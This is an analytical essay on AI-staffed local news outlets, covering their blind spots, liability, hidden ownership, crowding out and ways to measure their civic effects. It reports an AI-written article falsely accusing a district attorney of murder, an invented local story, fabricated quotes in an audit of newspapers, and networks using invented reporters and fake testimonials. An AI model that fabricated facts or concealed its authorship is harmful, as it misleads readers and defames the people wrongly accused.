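Most AI-staffed outlets that publish anything new rely on material that officials produce, such as meeting recordings and press releases. Hutchins reports that one new site, the Colorado Crier, emailed at least one Colorado state agency for permission to republish its news releases and promised to take down anything the agency later wanted removed. The promise does readers little harm while the site prints only what agencies send, but an outlet that depends on agencies' goodwill has a reason not to publish anything they would dislike.

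Newspapers also lean on press releases. Cifliku and Heuer cite research finding that journalists often receive data that press offices or academics have already polished, and rarely check the statistics themselves. The difference from an AI-staffed newsroom is that a reporter can ask what the release left out, and a clerk who knows the answer can phone the reporter.

Officials can also settle matters outside the recorded meeting. American open-meetings laws generally apply only when a majority of a public body gathers. On a five-member council, two members can agree on a contract by phone, and the city manager can brief the other three one at a time. Some states forbid officials to reach a decision through a chain of such conversations, but such chains are hard to prove. The public meeting then needs only a motion and a vote. A reporter who knows the council might notice that nobody discussed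 a $2 million contract and call a member to ask why. A summary of the recording would correctly report that the contract passed unanimously. There is no known case of officials doing this to avoid an AI outlet, though few have had a reason to yet.

A human editor could make up for some of this, but the editor may be too close to the officials. South Shore News uses AI to write stories about government meetings in 19 communities south of Boston. Its founder and editor, Justin Evans, also sits on the selectboard in Whitman, the town's elected governing body, according to *How AI-generated local news coverage undermines those who are trying to do* (Kennedy, 2026). Evans may well edit fairly, and he probably understands the board's business better than most reporters would. But when the board makes a bad decision, the only person at the outlet who could question it is a board member.

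### Routine items and shared blind spots

Many councils approve routine business in a single vote, without discussion, on a consent agenda. Software that judges importance by how much people said would rank these items last, even though an official who wanted to extend a friend's contract quietly would put it on the consent agenda.

An outlet that covers everything has the opposite problem. Suppose a council deals with 40 items at each of 24 meetings a year, and one of the 960 is improper. An outlet that publishes a short article on every item will report the improper one, but a reader who opens one article in 20 has only a 5% chance of seeing it, and must still recognize what is wrong with it. A newspaper editor who put that story on the front page would do more to expose the impropriety than the outlet did by publishing it.

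The documented cases of poor selection are fairly mild. Patch's newsletter for Frederick, Maryland, left out the local daily's stories, and Tucson Daily Brief's preview of the park renaming omitted the misconduct allegations that a television station had found. No AI outlet is known to have summarized a corrupt deal without recognizing that it was corrupt. Such a case would be discovered only if a reporter or prosecutor later uncovered the deal and somebody went back to the summary.

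Relying on one system creates another risk. All 45 Daily News titles use the same software, and Allen told Columbia Journalism Review that he expects the company's publications to cover thousands of communities within a few months. Suppose officials in 100 towns learn the same trick, such as splitting a large contract into pieces small enough to avoid competitive bidding. The numbers below use the invented probabilities of noticing from the exposure chain.

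| | Towns where someone notices, on average | Chance that nobody notices anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate newspapers, each with a 0.4 chance | 40 | practically zero |
| One system serving 100 towns, with a 0.9 chance | 90 | 10% |

A single AI system covering many towns does better on average than separate newspapers. But if it can't recognize a trick that officials use to hide misconduct in one town, it can't recognize it in any of them, and officials who get away with it can safely recommend it to officials in neighboring towns. With separate newspapers, at least one reporter would almost certainly notice, and reporters in the other towns could then look for the same trick. The company running a single system can correct a blind spot everywhere at once, but it first has to learn that the blind spot exists, usually from someone outside the system.

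### A false accusation of murder

In October 2024, an AI-driven network of local news sites called Hoodline reported that the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, had been charged with murder. In fact, the district attorney, Stephen Wagstaffe, had charged someone else. According to Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA Of Murder*, the error probably came from a post on X by Wagstaffe's office about a man facing trial for murder. The post began with the defendant's name, and X shows the account name just above the text, so the software apparently read "San Mateo County District Attorney" as the defendant's title. Looking up the district attorney's name would have caught the mistake.

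Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt and lives in the county, found a Hoodline story through Google News whose headline accused the elected district attorney of murder, and at first he believed it. He did not notice the small "AI" label beside the byline, and he wondered whether the office had passed the case to another prosecutor to avoid a conflict of interest. After he wrote about the error, Hoodline added a note blaming a "typo" that had created "ambiguity" about whether the prosecutor and the defendant were different people, according to Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024). The note understated the seriousness of the error.

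Errors like this give readers a good reason to doubt an outlet's true stories as well. Suppose that 5 in every 100 officials are corrupt. A newspaper exposes 40% of them and falsely accuses one honest official in 1,000. An AI outlet exposes 90% of them but falsely accuses one honest official in 50. The share of each outlet's accusations that are true is

newspaper: (0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 95%

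AI outlet: (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 70%.

The AI outlet finds more than twice as many corrupt officials, but a reader who knew these figures should expect nearly a third of its accusations to be false. Prosecutors and rival candidates would be wise to wait for another source to confirm a story, but a news desert may not have one. A corrupt official could also dismiss an accurate story by claiming the software made it up.

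Software can also invent an entire local story. *The Editorial*, which appears to be a newsroom run entirely by AI, published an account of a conservative media company that had bought 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama, replaced the journalists with AI and let the papers close. It included a retired teacher, identified by name and town, who printed her own newsletter for 73 subscribers. *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, a blog post by a supporter of local news, repeated the story as a warning. The blogger added a correction after a reader pointed out that the story did not seem to be real. Some of the newsrooms it described as closed still appeared to exist. The small details that make local reporting convincing are now easy to invent, and a reader in another state has little chance of spotting the fakes.

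### How often newspapers publish AI text

The murder story and the Alabama story are extreme. For a better idea of how common errors are, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector made by a company that employed some of the researchers.

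The AI detector Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as fully AI-written and the rest as a mixture of human and AI text. The share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. False alarms probably explain little of this, because Pangram wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of opinion articles from before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be mistakes. The exact share is less certain, because a second detector agreed on 98% of a sample of articles that Pangram had labeled human but only 78% of a sample that it had labeled AI.

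Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed using AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI.

The researchers also checked 100 articles labeled as AI-written and 100 labeled as human-written for claims that were false or unsupported by the sources. They found at least one in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. The typical errors were invented quotes, wrong statistics and wrong dates. Invented quotes are especially damaging to accountability reporting because the quoted official can truthfully deny saying them and so cast doubt on the rest of the story.

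The gap is too large to be chance, but AI-written text may not be the whole reason for it. Small papers published more of the AI articles, and they also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Models have also improved since the summer of 2025. And because people still wrote most of the articles, they probably also wrote most of the faulty ones:

AI-written: 5.2% × 0.41 = 2.1% of all articles

human-written: 90.9% × 0.05 = 4.5% of all articles.

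An outlet that publishes only AI-written articles has no majority of human-written articles to lower its overall error rate. At the audit's error rate, a site that published five unchecked articles a day would publish about two with a false or unsupported claim.

### Who is liable for a defamatory story

In the United States, the person or company that publishes a false and damaging story is generally liable for it, whatever tool wrote it. In the Hoodline case that would be Impress3, which owns the network, and Techdirt also blames the company. Google recommended the article, but federal law largely protects online services from liability for material that others supply. Hoodline would have trouble using that defense because its own software produced the text, although the law on AI-written articles is not well settled.

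A defamation case is harder for a public official to win than for a private person. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, an official has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court later held that failing to check a story is not enough to show recklessness; the publisher must have had serious doubts about its truth. This gives an odd advantage to a publisher who never reads the articles before publication. The operator of an automated site could argue that nobody there doubted the story because nobody had seen it. The official's lawyer could reply that it is reckless to publish the output of software known to invent facts without reading it. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court might accept either.

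A private person suing for defamation usually has to prove only that the publisher was careless, which would be much easier. If an AI outlet confused a paving contractor with a convicted fraudster of the same name, the contractor could point out that nobody had checked.

Most states protect fair and accurate reports of public proceedings from defamation claims, even when the reports repeat something untrue that was said there. That protection would cover an accurate AI summary of a meeting, but probably not one that attributed a resident's accusation to the wrong official or presented it as the council's finding.

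Liability is harder to assign at a franchise such as Daily News, because the company's software writes the articles and a local editor publishes them. Someone harmed by an article could reasonably sue both, and the outcome might depend on who controlled publication. For the 11 titles without an editor, the company would be the obvious target.

The threat of a lawsuit can weaken an outlet even when its story is true. A newspaper with a lawyer and libel insurance can ignore an angry letter from the mayor, but someone who runs a local site in the evenings may decide it is easier to delete the article.

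### Outlets that hide who runs them

Hoodline credited the murder story to "Eileen Vargas", a reporter who did not exist. It originally gave its invented reporters biographies and photographs, according to Miami New Times. It later removed these but kept the names, and announced that it would put an "AI" label beside them. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper called the *Argonaut* that consisted entirely of AI-written articles under the names of invented reporters.

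The largest known network to hide its origins was Good Daily. In January 2025, Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that its newsletters operated in 355 American cities and towns under names such as *Good Day Fort Collins* and *Today in Virginia Beach*. He later compiled a database of 337 of the newsletters, in 47 states. Software found local news stories, summarized them and sent out the newsletters. Matthew Henderson, a software engineer in New York, ran the network alone.

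Every newsletter's website carried the same seven testimonials, supposedly from local readers. The Limestone Post, a magazine in Bloomington, Indiana, found that one of them, "Randy K.", appeared to live in Terre Haute, Indiana, and in both Bloomington, Indiana, and Bloomington, Illinois. It also found that a routine story about safe streets displayed more than 4,000 likes and 833 comments, although neither the newsletter nor the student paper that first published the story let readers like or comment on it. The network's addresses in Indiana and Illinois belonged to mail-forwarding services. Many people said they had never signed up for the newsletters. Henderson suggested that friends or relatives had signed them up, but offered no evidence.

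Readers objected more to the deception than to the use of AI. In *Reporter exposes network of AI-generated 'local' newsletters*, Deck told Blum that most people who responded to his story felt lied to. He did not know how readers would react if a genuine local newsroom used the same technology to summarize its own stories.

An outlet that discloses its use of AI immediately loses some readers' trust. Russell and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 56% of Americans said they would be less confident in a news article if they knew AI had written it. They also cite experiments in which readers found the same text less credible once they learned a machine had written it, and studies showing that people rarely recognize AI text without help. Operators therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI, since they then lose trust only if somebody like Deck investigates. Each exposure probably makes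 readers more suspicious of the outlets that are open about it.

### Nobody to call the mayor

Before publishing a serious accusation, a reporter calls the person accused to check the facts. One call to Wagstaffe's office would have stopped the Hoodline story. The official also learns from the call that somebody is watching and may call again. An outlet that publishes automatically loses both benefits.

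The public also cannot easily question such an outlet. A resident of Pueblo, Colorado, had trouble finding out who was behind *Good Day Pueblo*. A journalist then emailed its editor in October 2024, followed up and heard nothing, according to KUNC's *Two Colorado cities are targets of AI-generated newsletters from NYC*. Deck learned which company was behind the network only by donating $5 to one of the newsletters and tracing the charge. Henderson agreed to talk after Deck began asking the advertisers how their ads had got into the newsletters. A city employee with evidence of wrongdoing would probably not go to that much trouble.

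Bylines partly show who will answer for a story. When the newspaper chain McClatchy began using AI to produce shortened versions of its reporters' articles in 2026, unionized reporters demanded that the company keep their names off the AI versions. Many of its newsrooms used editors' names instead, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

There is no known case of an official resigning, losing an election or facing charges because of something an AI-staffed outlet found without a reporter. This is weak evidence against the outlets, since most are new and Daily News only launched in October 2026. An outlet can also sometimes get a response with a small audience. South Shore News has 350 paying subscribers, or about 18 for each community it covers, but many of them are deeply involved in town politics, according to a *Boston Globe* report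 that Kennedy quotes. Eighteen people who attend meetings, know the selectboard and might run for it could put more pressure on officials than several hundred casual readers. They would also know enough to spot some of the software's mistakes.

### Crowding out

An AI outlet could do harm even if everything it published were true, because it might take money or attention from fuller reporting. Tim Regan-Porter of the Colorado Press Association worries that a digest will make a town's news needs seem met. He told Hutchins in December 2026 that such projects should be judged by whether they leave a community with more original reporting that somebody answers for. His worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that residents become less willing to pay for a reporter, or donors less willing to fund one, after a digest arrives.

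AI newsletters could harm local newsrooms more directly by competing for advertising. Good Daily sold ads beside summaries of other outlets' stories. A lawyer in Fort Collins who advertised there told Deck that the ads seemed to have had tens of thousands of views. In Bloomington, the publisher of the *B Square Bulletin* saw no remarkable change in traffic after the local newsletter launched, and the publisher of *The Bloomingtonian* noticed no difference. They might have missed a small change because Good Daily's links did not identify where readers came from. Their remarks also don't show how much advertising, if any, local newsrooms lost.

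The invented exposure chain, in which the newspaper had a 0.08 chance of exposing wrongdoing and the outlet that read every record had 0.029, gives a rough idea of how much loss a town could afford. If the two worked independently, a town with both would have a combined chance of

1 − (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.029) = 0.107.

If the outlet and the newspaper exposed wrongdoing independently, the newspaper's own chance of exposing it could fall by about a third, to 0.053, before the town was worse off than with the newspaper alone. But they would not be fully independent, because the newspaper's reporters also read the records. If the outlet found only wrongdoing that the newspaper would have exposed anyway, any drop in the newspaper's chance would leave the town worse off.

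The newspaper company McClatchy laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. The *Miami Herald* lost its city hall reporter, and Tacoma's *News Tribune* lost the reporter who covered city hall and the schools. The *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a staff of nine. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that executives told employees at a November 6 meeting that the company would rebuild itself around AI.

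The evidence that AI replaced the reporters is weak. A person close to the decision told the *New York Times* that the layoffs were about business performance in some areas, not AI. The company had other reasons to cut jobs, since it had lost 17% of its paid digital subscribers and 39% of its unique visitors in a year. But its explanations are hard to reconcile. It told the union in Idaho that an inability to pay wages was not behind the layoffs, yet its chief operating officer told the November meeting that the AI plan would provide cash "to keep the business afloat."

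McClatchy had used AI mainly to summarize articles its journalists had already written, not to do the city hall reporters' work, so with fewer reporters there would be less to summarize. It is now launching four websites, about true crime, the coastal South, outdoor life and college sports. If AI makes these articles very cheap to produce, a publisher may find them more profitable than city hall reporting. That would be another form of crowding out, with no outside competitor involved.

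### The founders' case

The people who run these companies say they want to support journalists. Ryan Heafy, a co-founder of 6AM City, told Owens that he is not trying to replace journalists. Warren St. John of Patch told Columbia Journalism Review that the company was developing a tool to recap town meetings for its own newsrooms. Henderson argued that Good Daily helped local publishers by sending them readers. An executive at the National Trust for Local News, which owns more than 60 newspapers, called that "frankly, horseshit". The Bloomington publishers' experience does not support Henderson's claim either.

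Allen says he would love to work with existing newspapers, and that Daily News would not compete with a paper that agreed to pay for his company's tools. A publisher could reasonably take that as a threat. Erin McIntyre, a co-owner of the *Ouray County Plaindealer*, told Hutchins that she could not see how a legitimate outlet that follows the profession's code of ethics could form such a partnership. She would rather show readers what makes her paper trustworthy than attach it to "pseudo-news sites".

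The founders' best argument is that many towns have no newspaper to protect. Critics tend to compare AI outlets with a good newspaper, but few places that have lost their reporters are about to get one back. Where nobody covers the council, even the weak outlet in the invented chain would raise the chance of exposure from zero to 0.029. The official in that example would then refuse bribes below $14,400, whereas before any bribe was worth taking. Regan-Porter himself accepts that a digest could be useful in such places.

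The argument applies less well to the places where many of these companies operate. Good Daily only summarized other outlets' stories, so it had little to offer a news desert. One Fort Collins resident wrote on Reddit that it was the only local news they got, but the newsletter drew on newsrooms that the resident could have followed directly. Still, the Limestone Post, despite its findings about the testimonials, thought the Bloomington edition did a good job of bringing the city's scattered outlets together in one place.

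Daily News does not depend on other newsrooms in the same way, because it works from records of meetings. But it has been looking for editors in Ouray and in Aurora, which has a respected weekly and reporters from larger outlets. The case for it is much better in the towns of a few hundred people where Allen says others have signed up. A town that size may never have had a reporter at its council meetings. If the council records them and somebody checks the summaries, Daily News could pass Regan-Porter's test there with fairly simple software.

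## How to measure whether the effects return

Nobody has yet measured whether an AI-staffed outlet brings back what a town lost when its newspaper closed. Simply comparing the town before and after the outlet opens would probably give a misleading answer.

Outlets choose their towns, which makes their effects hard to measure. Daily News opens where somebody offers to edit a paper, and its software needs a council that puts its meetings on record. A town with both probably already had livelier politics than its neighbors, so if more people run for its council two years later, the outlet may not be the cause. Timing can also mislead, because people are more likely to start an outlet just after a scandal, and the years after a scandal tend to be calmer whether or not anyone is reporting.

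The other problem is that newspapers keep closing and cutting staff nearby, so the outlook for a town without a new outlet is getting worse. Suppose that candidates contest 50% of council seats in a group of towns before an outlet opens there, and 47% three years later. The outlet seems to have done harm. But if the share in similar towns without an outlet fell from 50% to 42%, the outlet helped:

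effect = (47 − 50) − (42 − 50) = +5 percentage points.

### Comparing towns by launch date

The cheapest fair comparison uses outlets that companies are opening anyway. Researchers would compare towns that got an outlet early with towns that got one later, rather than with towns that never attracted one. Until the later towns get their outlets, they show roughly what would have happened in the early towns without one. This assumes that the launch date is unrelated to how a town was already changing. The assumption would fail if companies went first to growing towns, which have more advertisers, or if editors hurried to launch before a bitter election.

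Records of households' web browsing could show whether a new outlet gains readers and whether it takes them from an existing newspaper. *Paywalls* (Ang, Moorthy and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model. It combined such records with hand-collected data on the paywalls of every American daily, and found that paywalls reduced local readership and left a wealthier audience. The readers who dropped out turned to national outlets instead of other local sources.

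Towns that already have an outlet would be a poor comparison for towns that get one later. Matherly and Greenwood's corruption study had the same problem with court districts, but it hardly mattered because about 83% of their estimate came from comparing districts that lost a newspaper with districts that did not, and only 17% came from differences in timing. If every town in a study eventually gets an outlet, the whole estimate comes from differences in timing. Researchers would then need a method that compares each town only with towns still waiting for an outlet, and the study would end when the last town got one.

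### Drawing lots among towns that apply

A lottery would provide more convincing evidence. If Daily News drew lots among its 210 applicants to decide who launched first, the early and late towns would differ only by chance. A donor with more applicants than it could fund could award grants the same way.

A lottery still assumes that an outlet doesn't affect the towns waiting for one. If a mayor in a waiting town behaves better after reading about a scandal in the next town, the outlet looks less effective than it is. The result also applies only to towns where somebody wants an outlet. Researchers must keep a town in the early group even if its outlet shuts after six months, because otherwise they would count only the outlets that survived.

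The trial should include some towns with a human reporter and some without:

- *Waiting towns* get nothing for now.
- *Software-only towns* get an AI outlet whose editor checks drafts but does no reporting.
- *Reporter towns* get the same software and a full-time reporter.

The gap between software-only and waiting towns shows what the AI outlet adds by itself. The gap between reporter and software-only towns shows what phone calls, sources and disputes over records add. Researchers could then calculate how much of the combined effect the software supplies:

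software's share = (software-only − waiting) ÷ (reporter − waiting)

Suppose candidates contest 42% of seats in waiting towns, 44% in software-only towns and 50% in reporter towns. The rate is 2 points higher in software-only towns than in waiting towns, and 8 points higher in reporter towns, so the software's share is 2 ÷ 8, or a quarter. Unlike the restoration ratio, this calculation does not require an estimate of the damage a closure did. That helps because the closure studies mostly cover dailies, and many of these towns lost a weekly or never had a paper.

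The companies have a stake in the result, so the researchers should publish their plan for analyzing the data before the first outlet launches.

### Offering subscriptions to residents

Researchers could also randomize residents instead of towns, giving some a free subscription and comparing them with neighbors without one. This is cheaper, since one town can supply thousands of participants. The comparison is valid only if the people who get the subscription read it and don't pass much of it on. This design also cannot detect deterrence, because the mayor faces the same outlet whichever residents receive it.

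Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009), in *Does the Media Matter*, ran a randomized experiment before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia. It covered 3,347 households in a county outside Washington that said they took neither the *Washington Post* nor the *Washington Times*. The researchers randomly gave 965 households a free subscription to the *Post* for about ten weeks, gave 950 the same for the *Times*, and gave the other 1,432 neither. The papers had no effect on what people knew about politics, on their stated opinions or on turnout in that election. People who received either paper became more likely to support the Democratic candidate, and there was some evidence that they voted more in 2006.

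The experiment could not detect a change in turnout smaller than 3.6 percentage points. The American and Italian studies of newspaper openings found four new voters per hundred readers. At that rate, the free papers would have raised turnout by four points if everyone who got one had started reading it, and by two points if half had. The fact that the experiment did not detect an effect in 2005 therefore doesn't contradict those studies.

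Online subscriptions have done much worse than printed newspapers, which at least arrive at the door. University at Buffalo's *Making Local News Free to Read Does Not Increase Readership* (2026) describes an experiment by political scientist Andrew Trexler in Chatham County, North Carolina. During the 2022 midterm campaign, Trexler gave about half of the participants two months' free online access to *The News & Observer* of Raleigh. Only 19 of them (3.8%) logged in, and five used the subscription ten times or more. In Pennsylvania, Hopkins and Gorton offered 2,529 people free online subscriptions, as reported in *Unsubscribed and undemanding* (2024). CJR's *They Gave Local News Away for Free. Virtually Nobody Wanted It* (2024) reports that the subscriptions were to the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, and that 44 people accepted.

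Such low interest makes this kind of experiment nearly useless for studying turnout. If everyone who got a subscription read it, and reading it raised turnout by four points, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group to detect the change reliably. If only 3.8% read it, the average change would be 0.15 points, and each group would need about 1.7 million people.

Part of Trexler's experiment is closer to what AI outlets offer, since many of them are free email newsletters. *The News & Observer* also emailed dozens of newsletters to the people with free subscriptions. About a quarter opted out, but people opened more than half of the emails. The subscribers still knew no more about local politics than the comparison group, and were no more likely to vote or contact an official. With about 500 people in each group, Trexler could not have reliably detected a change in turnout smaller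 than about nine points, but a gain in knowledge large enough to matter should have been easier to detect. A newsletter about the reader's own town might do better than one from a newspaper in the next county.

People can learn a good deal from the news when they see it. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to run four experiments with about 15,000 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to true or false stories on subjects such as crime and the economy, presented either as news or as sponsored content, which advertisers can buy without an editor's approval. The stories strongly affected what readers believed to be the facts but barely changed their political attitudes or policy preferences. News affected readers' knowledge only modestly more than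 sponsored content did, so a false story from a careless outlet might mislead people almost as effectively as one from a respected newspaper.

Unfamiliar outlets seem to be at a disadvantage mainly in attracting readers. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that people avoid news sources they don't know, but that these sources can sway opinion about as much as established ones when people do see them. A trial of AI outlets should therefore measure readership first, because there is little point in looking for an effect on voters if hardly anyone reads the outlet.

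### Randomizing the news itself

Researchers can also randomize what outlets publish in a given week. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this with 33 mostly small American outlets in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject, such as how driverless cars might affect Uber drivers. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, randomly picked one for the articles to run, and compared the number of social media posts about the broader policy area in the two weeks.

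Over the week of publication, there were 13,166 extra posts, about 63% of a normal day's volume. The experiment took nearly five years to arrange, partly because competing outlets had to agree to share information. Outlets could withdraw before the draw, and they did not use breaking news because each story had to be suitable for publication in either week.

A company whose software covers many towns could run a similar experiment in weeks. Its software would pick one routine item from next week's council agenda in each of 100 towns. A lottery would choose 50 towns to get an article about the item before the meeting, and the rest would get one only afterward. Researchers would then count the residents who speak on each item. In the data that Yan and colleagues collected, residents made about 14 comments per regular council meeting in Ann Arbor and 26 in Seattle, so the number has some room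 to rise or fall. After a year of weekly draws, the company would have 5,200 observations, although those from the same town would not be fully independent.

This would show whether advance notice brings people to meetings, something the California journalists thought their shrinking newsrooms no longer did, but not whether officials become more honest. The company could not ethically hold back a story about a suspicious contract, so the lottery would have to cover only routine items.

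### How many towns a trial would need

A study's *power* is the chance that it will find an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually want 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power is

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80%.

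Matherly and Greenwood estimated that closures raised corruption cases by 0.073 on their logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.0254. The smallest effect they could reliably detect was therefore 2.8 × 0.0254 = 0.071, so their study was only just large enough to find what it found. A new outlet that undid half of the damage would lower cases by about 0.037. Detecting that would take nearly four times as much data:

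(0.071 ÷ 0.037)² = 3.7.

The study already used almost every federal court district, so a trial of AI outlets could not rely on counts of cases by district.

The bond market offers more data, but not enough. When Gao and colleagues compared closure counties with their neighbors, they found a difference of 7.3 basis points with a p-value of 0.012. That implies a standard error of about 2.9 basis points and a smallest detectable effect of 2.8 × 2.9 = 8.1, which is already more than the whole effect of a closure. Restoring half of the loss would lower yields by 3.65 points, and detecting it would take about five times the sample:

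(8.1 ÷ 3.65)² = 4.9.

The study of newspaper closures started from 204 closures, so a comparable study of new outlets would need about 1,000 counties, nearly a third of all counties in the country. The number is probably higher, because the closure study's method likely understates the standard error.

For turnout, the number of towns in each group depends on how much turnout changes from one election to the next for reasons unrelated to news. If those changes have a standard deviation of *s* percentage points and the outlet's effect is *d* points, then

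towns per group = 2 × (2.8 × *s* ÷ *d*)².

The table uses two values of *s*. One, 4 points, is an assumption. The other, 12.5 points, comes from the presidential elections that Gentzkow and colleagues studied, in which a one-point effect was 8% of a standard deviation.

| Effect of the outlet on turnout | Towns per group if *s* = 4 | Towns per group if *s* = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points (an additional daily, 1868–1928) | 2,800 | 27,200 |
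| 0.5 points (half of a first daily's effect) | 1,000 | 9,800 |
| 1.0 point (a first daily's full effect) | 250 | 2,450 |

Turnout probably varies less now than it did in the nineteenth century, but a contested race for mayor can still change it by far more than four points. Even 250 towns per group is a lot, since the country has only 238 news deserts, although most of these counties contain several towns. If all 210 Daily News applicants lived in different towns and half of them launched first, the trial could detect an effect of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the effect of a first daily newspaper before radio.

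Researchers can somewhat reduce the number of towns they need by pairing similar towns before drawing lots, as King and colleagues paired similar weeks, and by adjusting for each town's past turnout. If past turnout and population explained half of the variation, the trial would need half as many towns.

A trial with 250 towns in each of the three groups would also be expensive. At $60,000 each, the reporters would cost $15 million a year. The minimum Daily News fee would add about $900,000 a year for each of the software-only and reporter groups. Press Forward's funders invest about $200 million a year, so they could afford that. But the trial could detect only effects as large as a first daily's, unless the estimate of four points is too high.

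### How long researchers would have to wait

Bond yields and corruption cases also respond slowly. Gao and colleagues counted bonds as sold after a closure only from the third year, and they tested earlier and later starting points. The figures below are for revenue bonds.

| Start of the "after" period | Rise in yields (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 1 year after the closure | 6.0 |
| 2 years | 7.4 |
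| 3 years | 9.5 |
| 4 years | 10.0 |
| 5 years | 9.6 |

Each period runs to the end of the data, so the first row includes the later, larger increases. The rise in the first year or two alone was probably less than 6 points.

Court cases take at least as long. Charges come an average of 1.75 years after the last date in the charging documents, so schemes that ended in October 2026 would still be reaching court well into 2028. Matherly and Greenwood's estimates stabilized only three years after a closure. An outlet that opened in late 2026 therefore can't be judged on yields or prosecutions until about 2029, or perhaps later, because it needs time to win readers and sources.

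Elections come sooner, but many towns elect their councils only every two or four years, so a town in the trial might have just one election between the launch and 2029.

Because of this delay, a lottery over launch dates would be hard to use for studying bond yields. The waiting towns would have to go without an outlet for at least three years, which few applicants would accept. A lottery for grants would work better, because the losing towns would not be waiting for a launch date. Some of them might get an outlet by other means, which would make the effect look smaller.

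Some outlets will also close before the results arrive. If a third closed and their effects disappeared, the average effect across the towns would fall by a third. The trial would then need about 2.2 times as many towns to detect it, since (1 ÷ 0.67)² ≈ 2.2.

### Earlier measures and how outlets could game them

Some outcomes change within months. Improvement in these does not show that corruption has fallen or borrowing has become cheaper, but an outlet that improves none of them is unlikely to have achieved either. Outlets will have a reason to inflate these measures once their funding depends on them.

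| Early measure | What it tests | How an outlet could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular readers | Whether people see the news | Sign people up without asking |
| Original facts published | Reach and noticing | Publish trivial facts in bulk |
| Corrections | Whether the outlet deserves belief | Hide its mistakes |
| Records requests | Reach | Have software file hundreds |
| Officials' replies | Whether officials feel watched | Ask only easy questions |
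| Contested seats | Whether people act | Hardly at all |
| Residents' knowledge | Noticing and belief | Write stories to fit the survey |

Subscriber counts are easy to inflate, as the complaints about Good Daily suggest. Researchers should ask a random sample of residents whether they read the outlet, or use browsing data as Ang and colleagues did.

To count *original facts*, researchers could draw a random sample of an outlet's stories and check whether anyone had published each fact before. They should separate facts found in public records from facts somebody learned by asking, because a software-only outlet could publish many of the first kind and none of the second. Counting only facts about money, contracts, votes and misconduct would keep outlets from raising their totals by publishing every restaurant permit.

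An outlet can publish many *corrections* because it makes many mistakes or because it admits them, so rewarding outlets for few corrections would encourage them to hide errors. Tucson Daily Brief, which replaced its faulty story about school closures without a note, would have scored better on that measure than an outlet that admitted the error. It is better for independent checkers to look for errors in a random sample of articles and record what share of those errors the outlet corrected openly. About 430 articles from each group would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, so this test is much more practical than the turnout test.

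The raw number of *records requests* is almost meaningless now that AI agents can draft them. Too many requests could also overwhelm a small town's only clerk, who might then answer everyone more slowly. Researchers could instead count the documents that an outlet obtained and used in a story, and check whether it appealed when the city refused a request.

An outlet could raise its rate of *officials' replies* by asking easy questions, such as when the library opens. Researchers can avoid this by requesting the same document themselves, such as the city manager's contract, from every town in the trial and recording how long the answer took and whether it was accurate. A test like this in Bell would have exposed the false salary figures if the researchers had checked them against the budget. This test comes closer than the other early measures to detecting deterrence, because it measures how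 officials treat someone who has no connection with the outlet.

*Contested seats* are hard to fake, and measuring them takes fewer towns than measuring turnout. Detecting a rise in the contested share from 50% to 60% would take about 380 seats per group, or 77 towns with five seats each. The number would be higher in practice, because a town with one contested seat is likely to have others.

*Residents' knowledge* would change more than the other measures, the German experiments suggest. Yan and colleagues measured a gain of 21 points on one question among VoicesView's users. But they had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from people looking up the answer after the first survey. The question was also about procedure and came two days later, and the researchers call for studies of whether people gain lasting knowledge of local events. In a trial, researchers could write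 the questions from council minutes after the meetings, without looking at the outlet's coverage. The outlet then could not prepare its readers for the survey, and the survey would also show what the outlet had missed.

Even a gain in knowledge is hard to detect if few people read the outlet. If a quarter of a town read it and those readers gained 21 points, as VoicesView's users did, the town's average would rise by about five points, which a survey of roughly 1,500 people per group could detect. If only 5% read it, the average would rise by about one point, and the survey would need more than 35,000 people per group.

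### Where the data would come from

Much of the data already exists. LocalView, a research database, collects videos and transcripts of local government meetings from YouTube. The Council Data Project publishes free software that does something similar, and researchers have used it to track how often the Seattle, Portland and King County councils discussed subjects such as policing and homelessness. Xu and colleagues built software that can pick out residents' comments. City Bureau's Documenters have written notes on thousands of meetings, which give researchers a human account to compare with an AI outlet's report on the same meeting. Towns that post recordings may be better run than towns that don't, so the comparison towns should post them too.

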